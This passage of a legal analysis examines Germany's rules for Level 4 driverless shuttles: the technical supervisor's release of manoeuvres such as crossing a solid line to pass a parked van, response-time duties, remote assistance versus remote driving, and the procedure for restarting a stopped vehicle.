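Sometimes the vehicle has nothing useful to propose. The shuttle might misclassify the van as waiting traffic and propose only to wait behind it. Under section 1e(3), when an impairment prevents the equipment from managing the driving task by itself, it is enough that the vehicle can ask the supervisor in good time to specify a manoeuvre and can then carry it out by itself. The supervisor could, for example, mark a few points on the screen that lead round the van and back into the lane.

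The Bundesregierung gave two other examples. In the first, a faulty traffic light is stuck on red, and the vehicle needs someone to let it through. In the second, a vehicle that has stopped on the hard shoulder may drive on slowly to the nearest lay-by, where its passengers can get out. This moves the vehicle from one minimal risk condition to a better one.

The government's memorandum is not entirely clear about who comes up with the manoeuvre. The text of section 1e(3) mentions only manoeuvres that the supervisor specifies, but the explanation begins with the vehicle proposing one or more manoeuvres and adds that the supervisor should also be able to specify them where possible. Section 1e(3) also seems to offer such instructions from the supervisor as one way to meet the technical requirements, not as an additional duty, so whether a shuttle accepts them may depend on the manufacturer.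 A keeper would do well to ask about this before buying, because a shuttle that cannot take instructions is stuck if the supervisor rejects its only proposal.

Section 1e(2) no. 5 requires the vehicle to refuse a specified manoeuvre that would endanger people, but not one that merely breaks a traffic rule. Otherwise, a shuttle could not cross a solid line to pass a van blocking its lane. The supervisor's test is arguably wider, since "traffic safety" could also cover the risk of property damage, such as tearing off the van's open door.

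| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| To carry out a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed | The supervisor | The vehicle, if people would be in danger |
| To carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor has specified | The supervisor | The vehicle, if people would be in danger |
| To deactivate the driving function | The supervisor or a passenger | Nobody |
| To stop because of a fault, a system limit or a lost radio link | The vehicle | Nobody |

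The shuttle can cross the line only if both the supervisor and the driving system approve. This protects people well if one of them makes a mistake, but it can also cause a deadlock. If the system misidentifies a sheet of plastic flapping from the van as a person, the shuttle must not pass, even if the supervisor can clearly see that it is plastic.

### Whether release makes the crossing lawful

German traffic rules forbid crossing a solid line, and no provision of the 2021 Act states outright that a released manoeuvre is lawful. The supervisor's release might confirm that the law already allows the shuttle to pass the van, or it might create a new permission.

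Some of the Bundesregierung's remarks support the first view. It wrote that human drivers deal with such obstacles under the existing rules, especially section 6 of the road traffic regulations (StVO), and it called the breach "supposed" (*vermeintlich*). But section 6 requires a driver who passes an obstacle on the left to let oncoming vehicles through first. It does not lift the ban on crossing the line.

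The structure of the Act supports the second view. Under section 1e(2) no. 3, the vehicle has to stop only if it cannot continue without breaking traffic law, and it then proposes a manoeuvre under no. 4. If passing the van were already lawful, the shuttle would not have to stop or propose anything. Section 1f obliges the supervisor to release the manoeuvre when the conditions hold, and parliament can hardly have meant to oblige people to authorise offences. The government also wrote that the supervisor's task includes releasing manoeuvres "as permissible" in the specific situation even though they would break rules that apply in general. Its example was using the oncoming lane to drive round a crashed vehicle.

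On the better reading, therefore, a valid release makes the crossing lawful. The permission comes from the StVG, an act of parliament that ranks above the StVO, which is an ordinance. The supervisor is normally an employee of a bus company or its contractor and has no power to suspend traffic rules. The release only establishes that the statutory conditions for this exception hold.

The permission covers only one manoeuvre by one vehicle in the situation the supervisor has assessed, so the next shuttle to reach the van needs its own release. It allows the shuttle to cross the line, but the other traffic rules still apply, including the duty to give way to oncoming traffic. If the supervisor releases a manoeuvre that endangers traffic, the shuttle has no legal basis for crossing the line, which matters for liability.

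An explicit sentence in the StVO would have been clearer. The Bundesrat asked the government to examine whether the StVO needed consequential changes. It was also unsure whether operators would still need exemptions under the StVO once the Act was in force, though its example concerned vehicles with a restricted field of view, not road markings.

The committee's change to another clause does not help either. The bill required the vehicle to "observe" the traffic rules for drivers, and the Bundestag replaced this with a duty to "conform to" them. According to the committee, the vehicle must conform in a way that has the same effect. This makes sense for rules written for human eyes and hands, since a sensor can replace a glance over the shoulder. But it hardly excuses crossing a solid line, and reading it that way would make the release procedure superfluous in the very case the government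 designed it for.

### Police signals and blue lights

A police officer might arrive and wave the shuttle past the van. An officer's signals take precedence over road markings under the StVO, so the shuttle could then lawfully cross the line without a release. But it would have to recognise the officer and understand the gesture.

The Bundesrat wanted the Act to require this expressly. It proposed a clause requiring the vehicle's equipment to ensure compliance with police signals and instructions, and with the order to clear the way that an emergency vehicle gives with blue lights and siren. It argued that emergency vehicles are often on their way to save lives and that driverless vehicles must be programmed to clear the road at once.

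The German federal government rejected the proposal, saying there was no need to list these rules because they are already part of the traffic rules for drivers, which every Level 4 vehicle must follow.

The reply is legally convincing, because the duty exists with or without the extra clause, and singling out two rules might have suggested that the others mattered less. But it does not address the practical worry. A keeper can leave a difficult level crossing out of the operating area, but can't exclude officers directing traffic in the same way, because they can appear on any street.

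The supervisor can help in some of these cases. If the shuttle is standing behind the van and cannot interpret the officer's gesture, the supervisor can look at the pictures and tell it what the officer wants. An ambulance approaching from behind leaves no time for this, so the shuttle has to make room by itself.

### Assistance, intervention and remote driving

The German supervisor gives remote assistance, but someone watching a control room can't always tell whether a person there is assisting a vehicle or driving it. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on what happens inside the vehicle. The group includes researchers from the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, three other research institutions and two companies.

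The work of a driving system can be divided into three stages. In the "sense" stage, the system detects objects and predicts how they will move. In the "plan" stage, it chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, works out a collision-free path and sets the speed along it. In the "act" stage, it controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. If the vehicle processes a remote person's input only in the first two stages, that person is giving remote assistance. If the input goes directly to the act stage, the person is driving remotely.

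In the parked van example, telling the shuttle that the van is parked is an input to "sense". Releasing the overtaking manoeuvre or marking a path round the van is an input to "plan". Turning the shuttle's wheels by 10 degrees from the control room would be an input to "act" and would make the supervisor a driver.

The equipment at a workplace does not determine whether the work is remote assistance or remote driving. Shi and colleagues point out that a remote assistant could use a steering wheel and pedals. If the shuttle's software treats a turn of the wheel only as a hint about which way to go round an object, and then plans and drives the path itself, the person is still assisting. The same desk could therefore be used for both assistance and driving, but staff would always need to know which one they were doing.

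German law treats remote driving and technical supervision differently. Remote driving has been allowed on public roads since December 2025, under an ordinance limited to five years, and the person at the remote controls is legally the vehicle's driver. The technical supervisor is not, according to the Bundesrat. It cited the case law of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), under which a person drives only by operating at least some of the essential equipment that moves the vehicle. The Bundesrat concluded that the supervisor does not do this, although the shuttle would not have crossed the line without the supervisor's release. It also described a borderline case in which a passenger acts as technical supervisor in a car that still has a steering wheel and could become an ordinary driver within seconds by taking over.

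Wolf, Krauss and colleagues had proposed a third category, "remote intervention", in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025). As the later paper summarises it, the remote person overrides the driving system without driving the vehicle or assisting it, for example by releasing the vehicle to start or continue its journey, making it stop safely, switching it off or sounding its horn. Under this scheme, the German supervisor would be assisting when explaining to the shuttle what the van is doing, and intervening when letting the shuttle continue or deactivating it.

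Shi and colleagues omit the third category and count deactivation as assistance. But they define assistance as information that helps a vehicle continue its trip, and deactivation ends the trip. Deactivation is also the only command in the German scheme that the vehicle must always carry out. "Intervention" is a better label, though the choice has no legal consequence because neither assistance nor intervention makes the supervisor a driver.

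Their analysis also reveals a weakness in the vehicle's counter-check. They warn that a remote assistant may lead a vehicle to ignore an object it has detected and enter an area it would otherwise have avoided. The vehicle is then outside the conditions it was designed for and can no longer avoid collisions reliably, so somebody has to monitor it continuously. The counter-check works best in the case of the van, where the shuttle detects everything correctly and lacks only permission, and worst in the case of the flapping plastic. The supervisor could end that deadlock by telling the shuttle to disregard the plastic, but the shuttle would then be relying on the supervisor to see the part of the scene it had misread.

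### A request at every parked van

Kleemann and Arzt doubt that a request at every such obstacle is realistic, and the full procedure strengthens that doubt. When the shuttle stops behind the van, it enters the minimal risk condition, and the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the AFGBV, the supervisor must also investigate and document what triggered the stop before the vehicle leaves that condition. These steps are sensible after a brake failure but excessive when a van has stopped to deliver a parcel.

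In a hypothetical example, ten shuttles that each meet 12 badly parked vans in a shift would send the supervisor 120 requests. At one minute each, these would take two hours. If contacting the passengers and documenting the stop raised the time to three minutes each, they would take six hours, which is most of a shift.

One reply is that the procedure applies to fewer cases than it seems. Where the centre line is broken or missing, the shuttle may pass the van on its own once the oncoming lane is clear. The keeper also chooses the route, and the German federal government recommended considering existing traffic signs and markings when selecting an operating area. A keeper can avoid a shopping street with a solid line and many deliveries, or ask the authority to change the marking. These options help a shuttle on a fixed route much more than a taxi service that covers a whole district.

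The shuttle might also send its request earlier, while it is still approaching the van. Section 1e(2) no. 9 suggests this, since it requires the vehicle to indicate the need for a release with a sufficient time reserve. If the answer arrives in time, the shuttle might not have to stop. The wording of no. 4 arguably allows a proposal from a moving vehicle, since it links the proposal to the legal obstacle and does not require the vehicle to be stationary. However, the government mostly had in mind vehicles that were already standing safely.

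The shuttle has to stop behind the parked van because the law forbids it to cross the solid line, so even a perfect driving system would need the supervisor's approval. Better sensors and software will help a vehicle recognise that the van is parked and find a safe gap, but the government was too optimistic about this case when it expected the problem to shrink as the technology improved. Only a change in the rules can remove the need for approval, for example a provision that lets Level 4 vehicles cross a solid line to pass a stationary obstacle when the road is clear. Until then, the procedure is workable for small fleets on well-chosen routes but would become a serious burden for large ones in busy city centres.

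### Approval by habit

The other objection is that the supervisor may stop checking proposals properly. The screen shows one proposal, which is almost always sensible, and approving it gets the passengers moving again. If, for example, one proposal in 500 is unsafe and a supervisor receives 60 in a shift, an unsafe one appears about once every eight shifts. A supervisor who approves everything without looking would be right 99.8% of the time and would get little feedback to change the habit.

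The incentives also favour releasing the manoeuvre. A refusal leaves the supervisor with a stationary shuttle, impatient passengers and a blocked street, whereas a careless release usually has no consequences.

The Bundestag added a duty to the bill requiring the supervisor to assess each proposed manoeuvre. This rules out blind approval and matters if a court later has to decide who was at fault, but it does not ensure that supervisors stay attentive after dealing with dozens of vehicles in a day.

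A better answer is the vehicle's own check, which can catch a mistaken release before anyone gets hurt. It works well when the scene has changed, but is less good at catching errors in the original proposal, because the same sensors and software produce both the proposal and the check. If the shuttle failed to detect a child behind the van's open door when it planned the manoeuvre, it may fail again ten seconds later. The supervisor is then the only independent observer, and that safeguard is lost if they approve manoeuvres out of habit.

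Much therefore depends on what the supervisor sees. Shi and colleagues distinguish between a remote assistant who perceives the surroundings independently of the vehicle and one who relies on the objects that the vehicle has detected. The second arrangement is quicker and sends less data over the radio link. But a supervisor who sees only a diagram of the street, with the van and a green arrow round it, will miss the child because the shuttle has not detected it, so the control room needs the camera pictures for decisions like this one.

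The screen could also show several possible manoeuvres, since the Act allows the vehicle to propose more than one. A supervisor who has to choose between passing the van now, waiting another minute and staying put must at least compare them. A keeper could also test whether staff notice unsafe proposals by occasionally inserting one, with the vehicle set to ignore the answer.

Records would help to reveal a habit of releasing manoeuvres without checking them, but the statutory list does not mention refusals. Section 1g requires the keeper to store the number and times of releases, as well as commands sent to the vehicle from outside. A refusal sent as a command will therefore appear in the data, but a request the supervisor leaves unanswered may not. To find out whether supervisors ever refuse, an authority would need the number of requests as well as the number of releases. Keepers can record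 requests voluntarily, and should, because a supervisor who has released several thousand manoeuvres in a row without refusing one may be working with an excellent vehicle or may have stopped checking.

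## How long the supervisor may take to answer

When a shuttle stops behind a parked van and requests permission to pass, the supervisor may answer in five seconds or in five minutes. Neither the StVG nor the AFGBV sets a limit in seconds or minutes, and the government's memorandum on the 2021 Act does not suggest one. All three describe the supervisor's time in words such as "without delay" and "at any time". This wording assumes that a late answer delays the vehicle but does not make it less safe, because the vehicle stops or stays where it is if nobody answers. The government never put this assumption into a single sentence, and it holds for only some of the supervisor's duties.

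### What the texts require

The requirements come from several provisions of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the official edition of the StVG, and from the AFGBV.

| Duty | Who has it | Wording on time |
|---|---|---|
| To indicate that a release or a deactivation is needed | Vehicle | With a sufficient time reserve |
| To ask the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre | Vehicle | With a sufficient time reserve |
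| To report an impairment of its own functions | Vehicle | Without delay |
| To accept a deactivation | Vehicle | At any time |
| To release a manoeuvre that meets the conditions | Supervisor | As soon as the conditions hold |
| To deactivate the driving function when the vehicle indicates the need | Supervisor | Without delay |
| To assess status signals and start any measures needed to secure traffic | Supervisor | None |
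| To contact the passengers after a stop and start securing traffic | Supervisor | Without delay |
| To prove that deactivation and release are possible in the operating area | Keeper | At all times |
| To remove a stopped vehicle that endangers traffic | Not stated | Without delay |

The time reserve is a requirement on the vehicle, which must alert the supervisor early enough, but section 1e(2) no. 9 of the StVG does not specify what the alert must be early enough for. Under the parallel rule for Level 3 cars, the reserve runs until the car hands control to the driver, but a Level 4 vehicle never hands over control. The Bundesregierung explained in the memorandum only that the supervisor needs the reserve to fulfil the duties in section 1f. Those duties are to act "as soon as" something happens or "without delay", so the explanation is close to circular.

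The Act mentions the time reserve for releases and deactivations, and the government's explanatory memorandum extends it to status signals. This could matter for a warning such as falling battery voltage, which is most useful when it arrives early.

The AFGBV sets no exact time within which the technical supervisor must answer, although it does set exact times for the vehicle. Its formula for cases in which another vehicle cuts in allows a Level 4 vehicle 0.1 seconds to begin braking. When the Level 4 vehicle has to give way, the calculated time to a collision with the other road user must stay above three seconds.

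### "Without delay", "at any time" and checking on a signal

The German word for "without delay" is *unverzüglich*. Section 121 of the Civil Code defines it as "without culpable hesitation", and lawyers apply that definition in many other fields. This standard is looser than "immediately". A person may take as long as the task reasonably needs, including time to consider the facts, but may not put it off.

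The time *unverzüglich* allows depends on the task. A Level 3 driver must take back control *unverzüglich*, which in practice means within seconds. Under the same Act, the KBA must delete certain data *unverzüglich* once it no longer needs them, but nobody would expect it to do so within seconds. The AFGBV also uses the word for reporting staff changes to the authority and for writing up maintenance work.

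The definition also depends on fault, so the length of the wait alone does not determine whether the supervisor has broken the rule. Suppose two shuttles stop and the passengers in each wait four minutes for a call from their supervisor. One supervisor was guiding an ambulance crew to another vehicle, and the other was on the phone to a friend. The supervisor who was talking to a friend has breached the duty, but the one who was helping the ambulance crew probably has not. The keeper may still be at fault for having too few people on duty.

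"At any time" mostly describes what must be possible. The vehicle must always accept a deactivation command, and the keeper must prove that the command can reach it everywhere in the operating area. Neither rule requires anyone to watch a screen. The idea that the supervisor personally must be ready at any time comes from the memorandum, in which the Bundesregierung wrote that the supervisor must be prepared to deactivate the vehicle or release a manoeuvre when the vehicle requests it.

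The government's term *Evidenzkontrolle* usually refers in law to a court correcting only obvious errors. Here it means that the supervisor checks only in response to a signal. Section 1e(2) no. 1 of the StVG correspondingly requires the vehicle to manage the driving task without permanent monitoring.

Trial vehicles have to meet a stricter rule. To get a trial permit for a driverless system, the AFGBV requires the keeper to show how a supervisor on site will monitor it permanently. The drafters therefore deliberately left constant monitoring out of the requirements for approved vehicles. That seems right, since a vehicle that needs constant monitoring is hardly Level 4.

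Nobody has defined readiness, so it is unclear whether the supervisor may make coffee, leave the room, or doze with the alarm turned up. Level 3 drivers already had this problem. They must be able to take over at any time, but section 1b does not list what they may do in the meantime, so they have to guess whether they may read a newspaper or wear headphones. The government used the same wording for supervisors in 2021 and again did not define it.

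The vagueness probably matters less in a control room than in a car. A driver decides alone and on the spot, whereas a keeper can write down who covers breaks, how loud the alarm is and when a second person has to step in. If something goes wrong, a court can compare the supervisor's actions with those instructions. But the Act gives a keeper who writes no instructions little guidance on what they should have contained.

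### Level 3 drivers and rules elsewhere

The comparison with Level 3 explains why the government could leave out a maximum response time. A Level 3 car relies on the driver when it reaches its limits, and it may still be moving then, so a driver who reacts late can cause an accident.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets a minimum time that a car must give its driver to respond to a prompt to take over. If the driver ignores the prompt, the car must eventually stop by itself, but it normally may not begin stopping until ten seconds after the prompt started.

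A Level 4 vehicle doesn't have to give the supervisor time to respond before it acts. When it reaches a system limit, it begins to stop, and the supervisor acts afterwards, so a figure like the ten seconds would have no function.

The Level 3 rule will apply to few drivers in Germany. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand.

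Switzerland uses the same wording as Germany. Its ordinance *Automatisiertes Fahren* requires the system to indicate "with a sufficient time reserve" that a human needs to intervene, and lists the risk-minimising manoeuvre as a separate duty.

EU rules could add a response time, but they would be unlikely to replace the German wording. Under the StVG, an EU type approval under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 can now replace a KBA operating permit. However, section 1e(1) lists the technical equipment, including the time reserve, as a separate condition. The supervisor's duties in section 1f apply to every vehicle with an autonomous driving function, whoever approved it. As the Act is worded, a supervisor could therefore meet an EU deadline and still act too slowly under German law.

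### What happens in 20 seconds

A vehicle cannot keep driving while it waits for the supervisor to answer, because it would travel too far. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres a second, so it would travel about 278 metres if the supervisor took 20 seconds. If it instead braked at 3 metres per second squared, it would stop after about 4.6 seconds and 32 metres.

The braking rate and the wait are both illustrative. Braking at 3 metres per second squared is firm but well short of an emergency stop, and 20 seconds is a guess at how long a person might need to notice an alert, look at the pictures and decide. Studies of control rooms have measured real response times, which are relevant to staffing.

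Under other assumptions, the vehicle can still stop well before the supervisor answers. At the AFGBV's limit of 2.4 metres per second squared for vehicles with standing passengers, the stop takes 5.8 seconds and 40 metres. A lorry at 80 km/h that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in 7.4 seconds and 82 metres. If it kept going at 80 km/h during a 20-second wait, it would travel 444 metres.

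Real stops will often take longer. The German federal government expected the vehicle to adapt to the traffic and the severity of the fault, typically by using the next available stopping place instead of making an emergency stop. The shuttle might then take half a minute to reach a bus stop, but it drives there under its own control without waiting for permission.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the time reserve. Suppose the shuttle recognises the parked van from 150 metres away. It has to start braking about 32 metres before the van, so it can drive another 118 metres at 50 km/h, which takes 8.5 seconds. If it sends its request at once and the supervisor answers within that time, it may not have to stop at all. If the answer takes longer, the shuttle stops without endangering anyone, so whether the reserve is "sufficient" in this case affects how smoothly traffic flows.

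With an early request, however, the supervisor may not be able to see from 150 metres away whether the van's driver is still at the wheel or whether somebody is unloading on the far side. Answering then could save the shuttle a stop, but the supervisor would be relying on the worst pictures of the whole approach. It's usually better to let the shuttle stop before a manoeuvre into the oncoming lane.

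### Releasing a manoeuvre

The assumption works best for releases, because the vehicle is usually standing safely when it needs one. The shuttle can wait behind the van if the supervisor takes three minutes to look at it.

A vehicle can still be waiting for the supervisor after the obstacle has gone. Under the AFGBV, a vehicle without conventional controls may leave the minimal risk condition only if the supervisor initiates it. If a van blocking such a shuttle drives away after one minute and the supervisor answers after five, the shuttle stands for four more minutes with its hazard lights on, although the lane ahead is empty. Drivers behind it will be annoyed, and some will cross the solid line to get past.

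A late release can indirectly contribute to an accident, particularly if the vehicle has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as just beyond a bend. It can also harm a passenger who urgently needs to be somewhere, as could plausibly happen on a route between a care home and a medical centre. But these dangers come from standing still for too long, and the supervisor can deal with most of them without giving a release, for example by calling an ambulance.

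An answer can also arrive after the scene has changed. The supervisor might study the pictures, turn to another alert, and press the release button 40 seconds later, when a cyclist may have pulled up beside the shuttle. Such a late release is tolerable because the vehicle does its own check before it moves. Neither the Act nor the ordinance sets an expiry time for releases, but a manufacturer could easily make the vehicle ignore any release that arrives more than, say, 15 seconds after the supervisor opened the last picture.

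A deadline could make releases more dangerous, because a supervisor who has to answer within ten seconds will be tempted to approve the manoeuvre before checking the pictures properly. Since the shuttle is already stationary, there is little reason to set one.

### A fault the vehicle has not noticed

Deactivation differs because the vehicle may still be moving. Under section 1f(2) no. 2, the supervisor must deactivate the driving function without delay as soon as the vehicle indicates that this is necessary. A vehicle that has detected a serious fault must also put itself into the minimal risk condition, so it should already be stopping when the request appears in the control room. It will usually have stopped even if the supervisor reacts 20 seconds late.

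The dangerous case is when the supervisor receives no request. For example, a minor collision in the depot might bend a sensor bracket. The shuttle then calculates its position as half a metre to the left of where it really is, and passes cyclists much too closely. Its self-monitoring detects no fault, so the vehicle does not stop and the supervisor gets no alert.

Someone else, such as a passenger or a police officer, has to notice how close the cyclists are and call the control room. If the supervisor then needs 20 seconds to answer, understand the problem and find the right vehicle on the screen, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h drives 278 metres in the meantime and another 32 while it brakes. It could meet several more cyclists on the way, so a late answer clearly reduces safety in this case.

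Passengers can deactivate the vehicle themselves with a switch, so the most urgent step doesn't have to wait for the supervisor. This works only if someone is on board, recognises the danger and dares to press the switch. The AFGBV also mentions a way for emergency crews to shut down the autonomous functions, but only after an accident.

The Act's wording is also too narrow. The duty in no. 2 begins when "the vehicle system" indicates that deactivation is necessary, so, read literally, it does not cover a call from a frightened passenger. The supervisor clearly has the power to deactivate the shuttle at any time, and general duties of care would hardly allow them to ignore such a call. Still, it is odd that the express duty covers the case where the vehicle should be stopping anyway but not the case where only a person can stop it. Parliament could fix this by requiring deactivation whenever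 the supervisor learns of a danger from any source.

Watching the vehicles constantly would help less than one might expect, because a person who watches video from several vehicles for hours may well miss that one is passing cyclists half a metre too closely, and the picture might come from the misaligned sensor itself. The approval tests, the inspection before each day's service and the vehicle's own monitoring have to catch most such faults. For the ones they miss, a telephone number on the outside of the shuttle that reaches the control room directly would be more useful than constant watching, together with a stop button that the supervisor can press while the caller is still explaining.

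Deactivation makes the shuttle bring itself to a stop, but where it stops may depend partly on data from the misaligned sensor. It might end up half a metre into the cycle lane, which is still much better than carrying on.

### Warnings before a stop

Section 1f(2) no. 3 requires the supervisor to assess status signals but does not specify how quickly. The omission seems harmless for the routine messages among these signals, which call for no action.

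Some of them are warnings, though, and an early reaction can let the vehicle stop in a safer place. For example, the shuttle may report slowly falling tyre pressure while it is still fit to drive. A supervisor who reads the message at once can have it pull in at the next lay-by. If nobody reacts for two minutes, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h will be 1.7 kilometres further on, possibly in a tunnel, when the pressure drops so low that it has to stop by itself.

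Stopping the vehicle does not necessarily make a delay harmless. A sensible control room would sort signals by urgency, so that a worn wiper blade does not trigger the same sound as a failing tyre. The AFGBV comes close to requiring this, since the manufacturer's operating manual must enable the supervisor to react correctly to faults, but the regulation does not mention priorities or response times.

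### Passengers and traffic after the stop

Once the vehicle has stopped, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay, whether the vehicle or the supervisor initiated the stop. The German federal government wrote that the supervisor has to tell them what is happening and what they should or can do.

Stopping the vehicle does not make a delay safer when passengers need to hear from the supervisor, and the stop may itself create the danger. If a shuttle carrying six elderly passengers stops in its lane without warning, they won't know whether it has broken down or whether another car is about to hit it from behind. If nobody speaks to them for three minutes, one of them may open the emergency exit and step into traffic. A smell of smoke would make this more likely, and getting out might then be the right decision, as long as somebody tells them which side is safe. A passenger who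 has collapsed needs help within minutes, and the other passengers may expect the control room to call for it.

As soon as the shuttle stops, a recorded announcement could tell the passengers to stay seated and promise that a person will speak to them shortly. On its own it would probably not satisfy section 1f, because the Act gives the duty to a natural person and a recording cannot answer questions. But it costs little and works even when the supervisor is busy.

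A notice in the shuttle with a telephone number still works when the radio link has failed, though it is only a fallback. The vehicle has then stopped because it cannot reach the supervisor, and the supervisor may be unable to reach the passengers. The government had this problem partly in mind when it explained that "sufficient" radio links meant redundant ones, so that if one link fails, another should remain.

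The law uses the same wording for securing the traffic as for contacting the passengers, but the timing differs. A following driver may hit the stopped shuttle within a few seconds, too soon for any supervisor to do much. The most urgent measure is switching on the hazard lights, which the vehicle does on its own as part of every stop.

The supervisor's part begins after that. The Bundesregierung expected the supervisor to make sure that the vehicle does not obstruct traffic, to make an emergency call if necessary, and to contact other road users or the emergency services. The longer these steps take, the greater the danger. If one car approaches every ten seconds, a five-minute delay in calling the police exposes about 30 more drivers to the obstacle. Nearly all of them will drive round it on a quiet residential street, but one may not see it in time if it is beyond a bend on a country road.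 There is also a duty to clear the road, which usually takes much longer than a telephone call.

### Who should set the figure

Leaving the figure to the manufacturer makes sense. A shuttle driving at 20 km/h in a pedestrian area and a lorry on a motorway create quite different dangers when they stop, and a single number in the Act would suit neither. The Bundesregierung left the term "system limits" undefined for a similar reason, because it expected vehicles to differ in ability and wanted to keep the law open to new technology. It did not give this reason for the time reserve, but the same reasoning applies there.

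The safety concept is also a suitable place to set a maximum response time, because the AFGBV lets the manufacturer reduce risks there through organisational measures, and a response time limit is one. The manufacturer could specify, for example, that a person must speak to the passengers within 60 seconds of a stop, or that the shuttle may use a certain road only if the supervisor can deactivate it within ten seconds of a call. The keeper would know the limit, because the manufacturer must hand over the concept with the vehicle.

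This approach is weak because the manufacturer need not specify a response time. The AFGBV's minimum requirements for the operating manual include a concept of roles, rights and duties and the measures to take after a disruption, but no response times. Manufacturers also have little reason to set a demanding limit, since it would make their vehicles more expensive to run and so harder to sell. Even if a manufacturer specifies 60 seconds, the keeper decides how many people are on duty at night.

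The authorities can partly close this gap. The KBA may attach conditions to the operating permit, and the authority that approves the operating area may attach conditions to that approval if they are needed to ensure its requirements continue to be met. The area authority can better judge what response time to set because it knows the roads. It could accept several minutes for a shuttle on a hospital campus and require a much shorter time on a fast main road.

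A better rule would require every safety concept to state a maximum response time for contacting passengers, for starting to secure traffic and for deactivating a vehicle after a report from outside. The law would not have to set these times itself. The KBA could then compare manufacturers' figures and ask about outliers. Releases could stay without a deadline, because rushing them is more dangerous than delaying them.

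Whoever sets a figure for the response time needs a way to check it. The records that the StVG requires would make this fairly easy for releases, because the AFGBV requires the vehicle to log the time of each release to the second, along with its speed and the status of its lights. If the recording starts early enough, an authority could work out how long the shuttle had been standing with its hazard lights on before the supervisor answered. The list of required data has no separate entry for conversations with passengers. A call through the shuttle's intercom may count as information sent to the vehicle from outside, whose transmission time the vehicle must record, but a call to a passenger's mobile phone would not appear in the vehicle's records. Keepers should log both kinds of call, because after an ordinary stop, a delay is most likely to hurt someone if it occurs in the first contact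 with the passengers.

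## Getting a stopped vehicle moving again

After a shuttle has stopped itself with its hazard lights on, the technical supervisor must investigate what triggered the minimal risk condition and whether the stop was necessary, then record the result, before ending the condition. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr set this order in section 14(3) of the AFGBV.

### Investigating before restarting

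What triggered a stop is a separate question from whether the stop was necessary. If a passenger leans on the emergency switch by accident, the trigger is obvious and the stop was unnecessary. If the shuttle stops because its front camera's view is blocked, the supervisor has to find out whether the cause is fog on the road or water in the camera housing. A leaking housing is a defect, so stricter rules apply than for fog, which leaves the shuttle in working order.

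Section 14(3) does not require anyone to visit a stopped vehicle to get it moving again, and it prescribes no form for the record. If the vehicle has stopped behind a parked van, looking at the camera images and writing one line in a log should be enough.

The ordinance also doesn't expressly require the cause of the stop to be gone before the shuttle restarts. This hardly matters with fog, because the shuttle has to stop again if fog still blocks its sensors. It matters more when the vehicle cannot detect the cause, for example if a passenger pressed the switch because another passenger was threatening them. The transport ministry's later ordinance on remote driving is stricter and allows driving to resume only after someone has identified the trigger and dealt with it.

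A vehicle without conventional controls can leave the minimal risk condition only if the supervisor initiates it. The technical annex does not restrict vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals in this way. The annex therefore does not prevent a robotaxi built from an ordinary van from setting off by itself when a lost radio link returns, while a shuttle without those controls has to wait for the control room. There is little reason for this difference, and a cautious keeper would make both vehicles wait.

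Because of this restriction, a shuttle that stops when it loses mobile reception has to stay there until the connection returns or somebody comes to fetch it, since it cannot receive the instruction to continue.

### After a defect

If a defect caused the stop, the shuttle may not drive on by itself. Section 14(3) requires the supervisor to take over the driving manually until someone has durably repaired the defect. If the keeper agrees, section 14(2) lets the supervisor use trained helpers, who may drive the vehicle if they hold a licence for its class. The supervisor therefore does not have to leave the control room and the other vehicles unattended, as a literal reading of section 14(3) would require. In practice the keeper will send a mobile technician.

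The word "durably" (*nachhaltig*) rules out some quick fixes. If the steering computer reports a fault and the supervisor restarts it from the control room, the message may disappear. That would be hard to call a durable repair unless somebody knows why the fault occurred, because it may well return at the next junction.

The rule also narrows an option that the government described in 2021, when it wrote that a vehicle on the hard shoulder could drive slowly to the next lay-by after a release. If the vehicle is there because of a defect, a person now normally has to drive it. That makes sense for faulty brakes but less so for a failed side sensor, since the vehicle may have driven slowly to its stopping place without trouble a minute earlier.

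### When the stop endangers traffic

If the stopped vehicle endangers the safety and flow of traffic, however, someone must remove it from the road without delay. The investigation takes place afterwards and uses stored driving data.

The draft of the AFGBV that the government sent to the Bundesrat in 2022 did not contain this rule. The transport committee proposed it in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), the committees' recommendations on the draft. The committee pointed out that a defect requires the supervisor to be on the spot, but that the draft set no deadline for anyone to get there. It expected stranded vehicles to obstruct and endanger traffic more than necessary, and argued that they must not do so more than conventional vehicles. It also worried about public acceptance of the technology. The final ordinance contains the committee's two sentences word for word.

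The exception suspends both the duty to investigate first and the rule that a person must drive a defective vehicle. If a working shuttle has stopped just beyond a bend, letting it drive on is usually the quickest way to remove it, and the supervisor can do the paperwork later. If the shuttle is defective but can still drive safely, the supervisor could arguably let it drive itself slowly to the next bus stop. A vehicle with conventional controls cannot do this, because the annex requires its autonomous function to stay locked while the fault lasts.

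By the time the supervisor investigates a stop, the van has gone and the fog may have lifted, so the supervisor can judge whether the stop was necessary only from what the vehicle recorded. The ordinance is slightly inconsistent about who may use this data. Section 15(2) allows only the KBA and the competent authority to use the stored data, and only to check compliance with the approval, yet section 14(3) requires the supervisor to investigate with stored driving data. Section 14(3) must prevail for this purpose, since otherwise nobody could carry out the investigation, but a cross-reference would have avoided the problem.

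### Ways to move the vehicle

Every vehicle approved under the AFGBV must have some means for a person to drive it, even if it has no steering wheel. For a person to drive it above walking pace, the vehicle must have a proper driver's seat. At walking pace, the driver may stand outside and use a hand-held control from at most 6 metres away, measured in a straight line. The manufacturer must enforce that distance by technical means.

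| Means | Where the person is | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released or specified manoeuvre | Control room | Chosen by the vehicle | Normally unavailable after a defect |
| Driver on board | Driver's seat | Ordinary traffic speed | The vehicle needs a seat and someone has to reach it |
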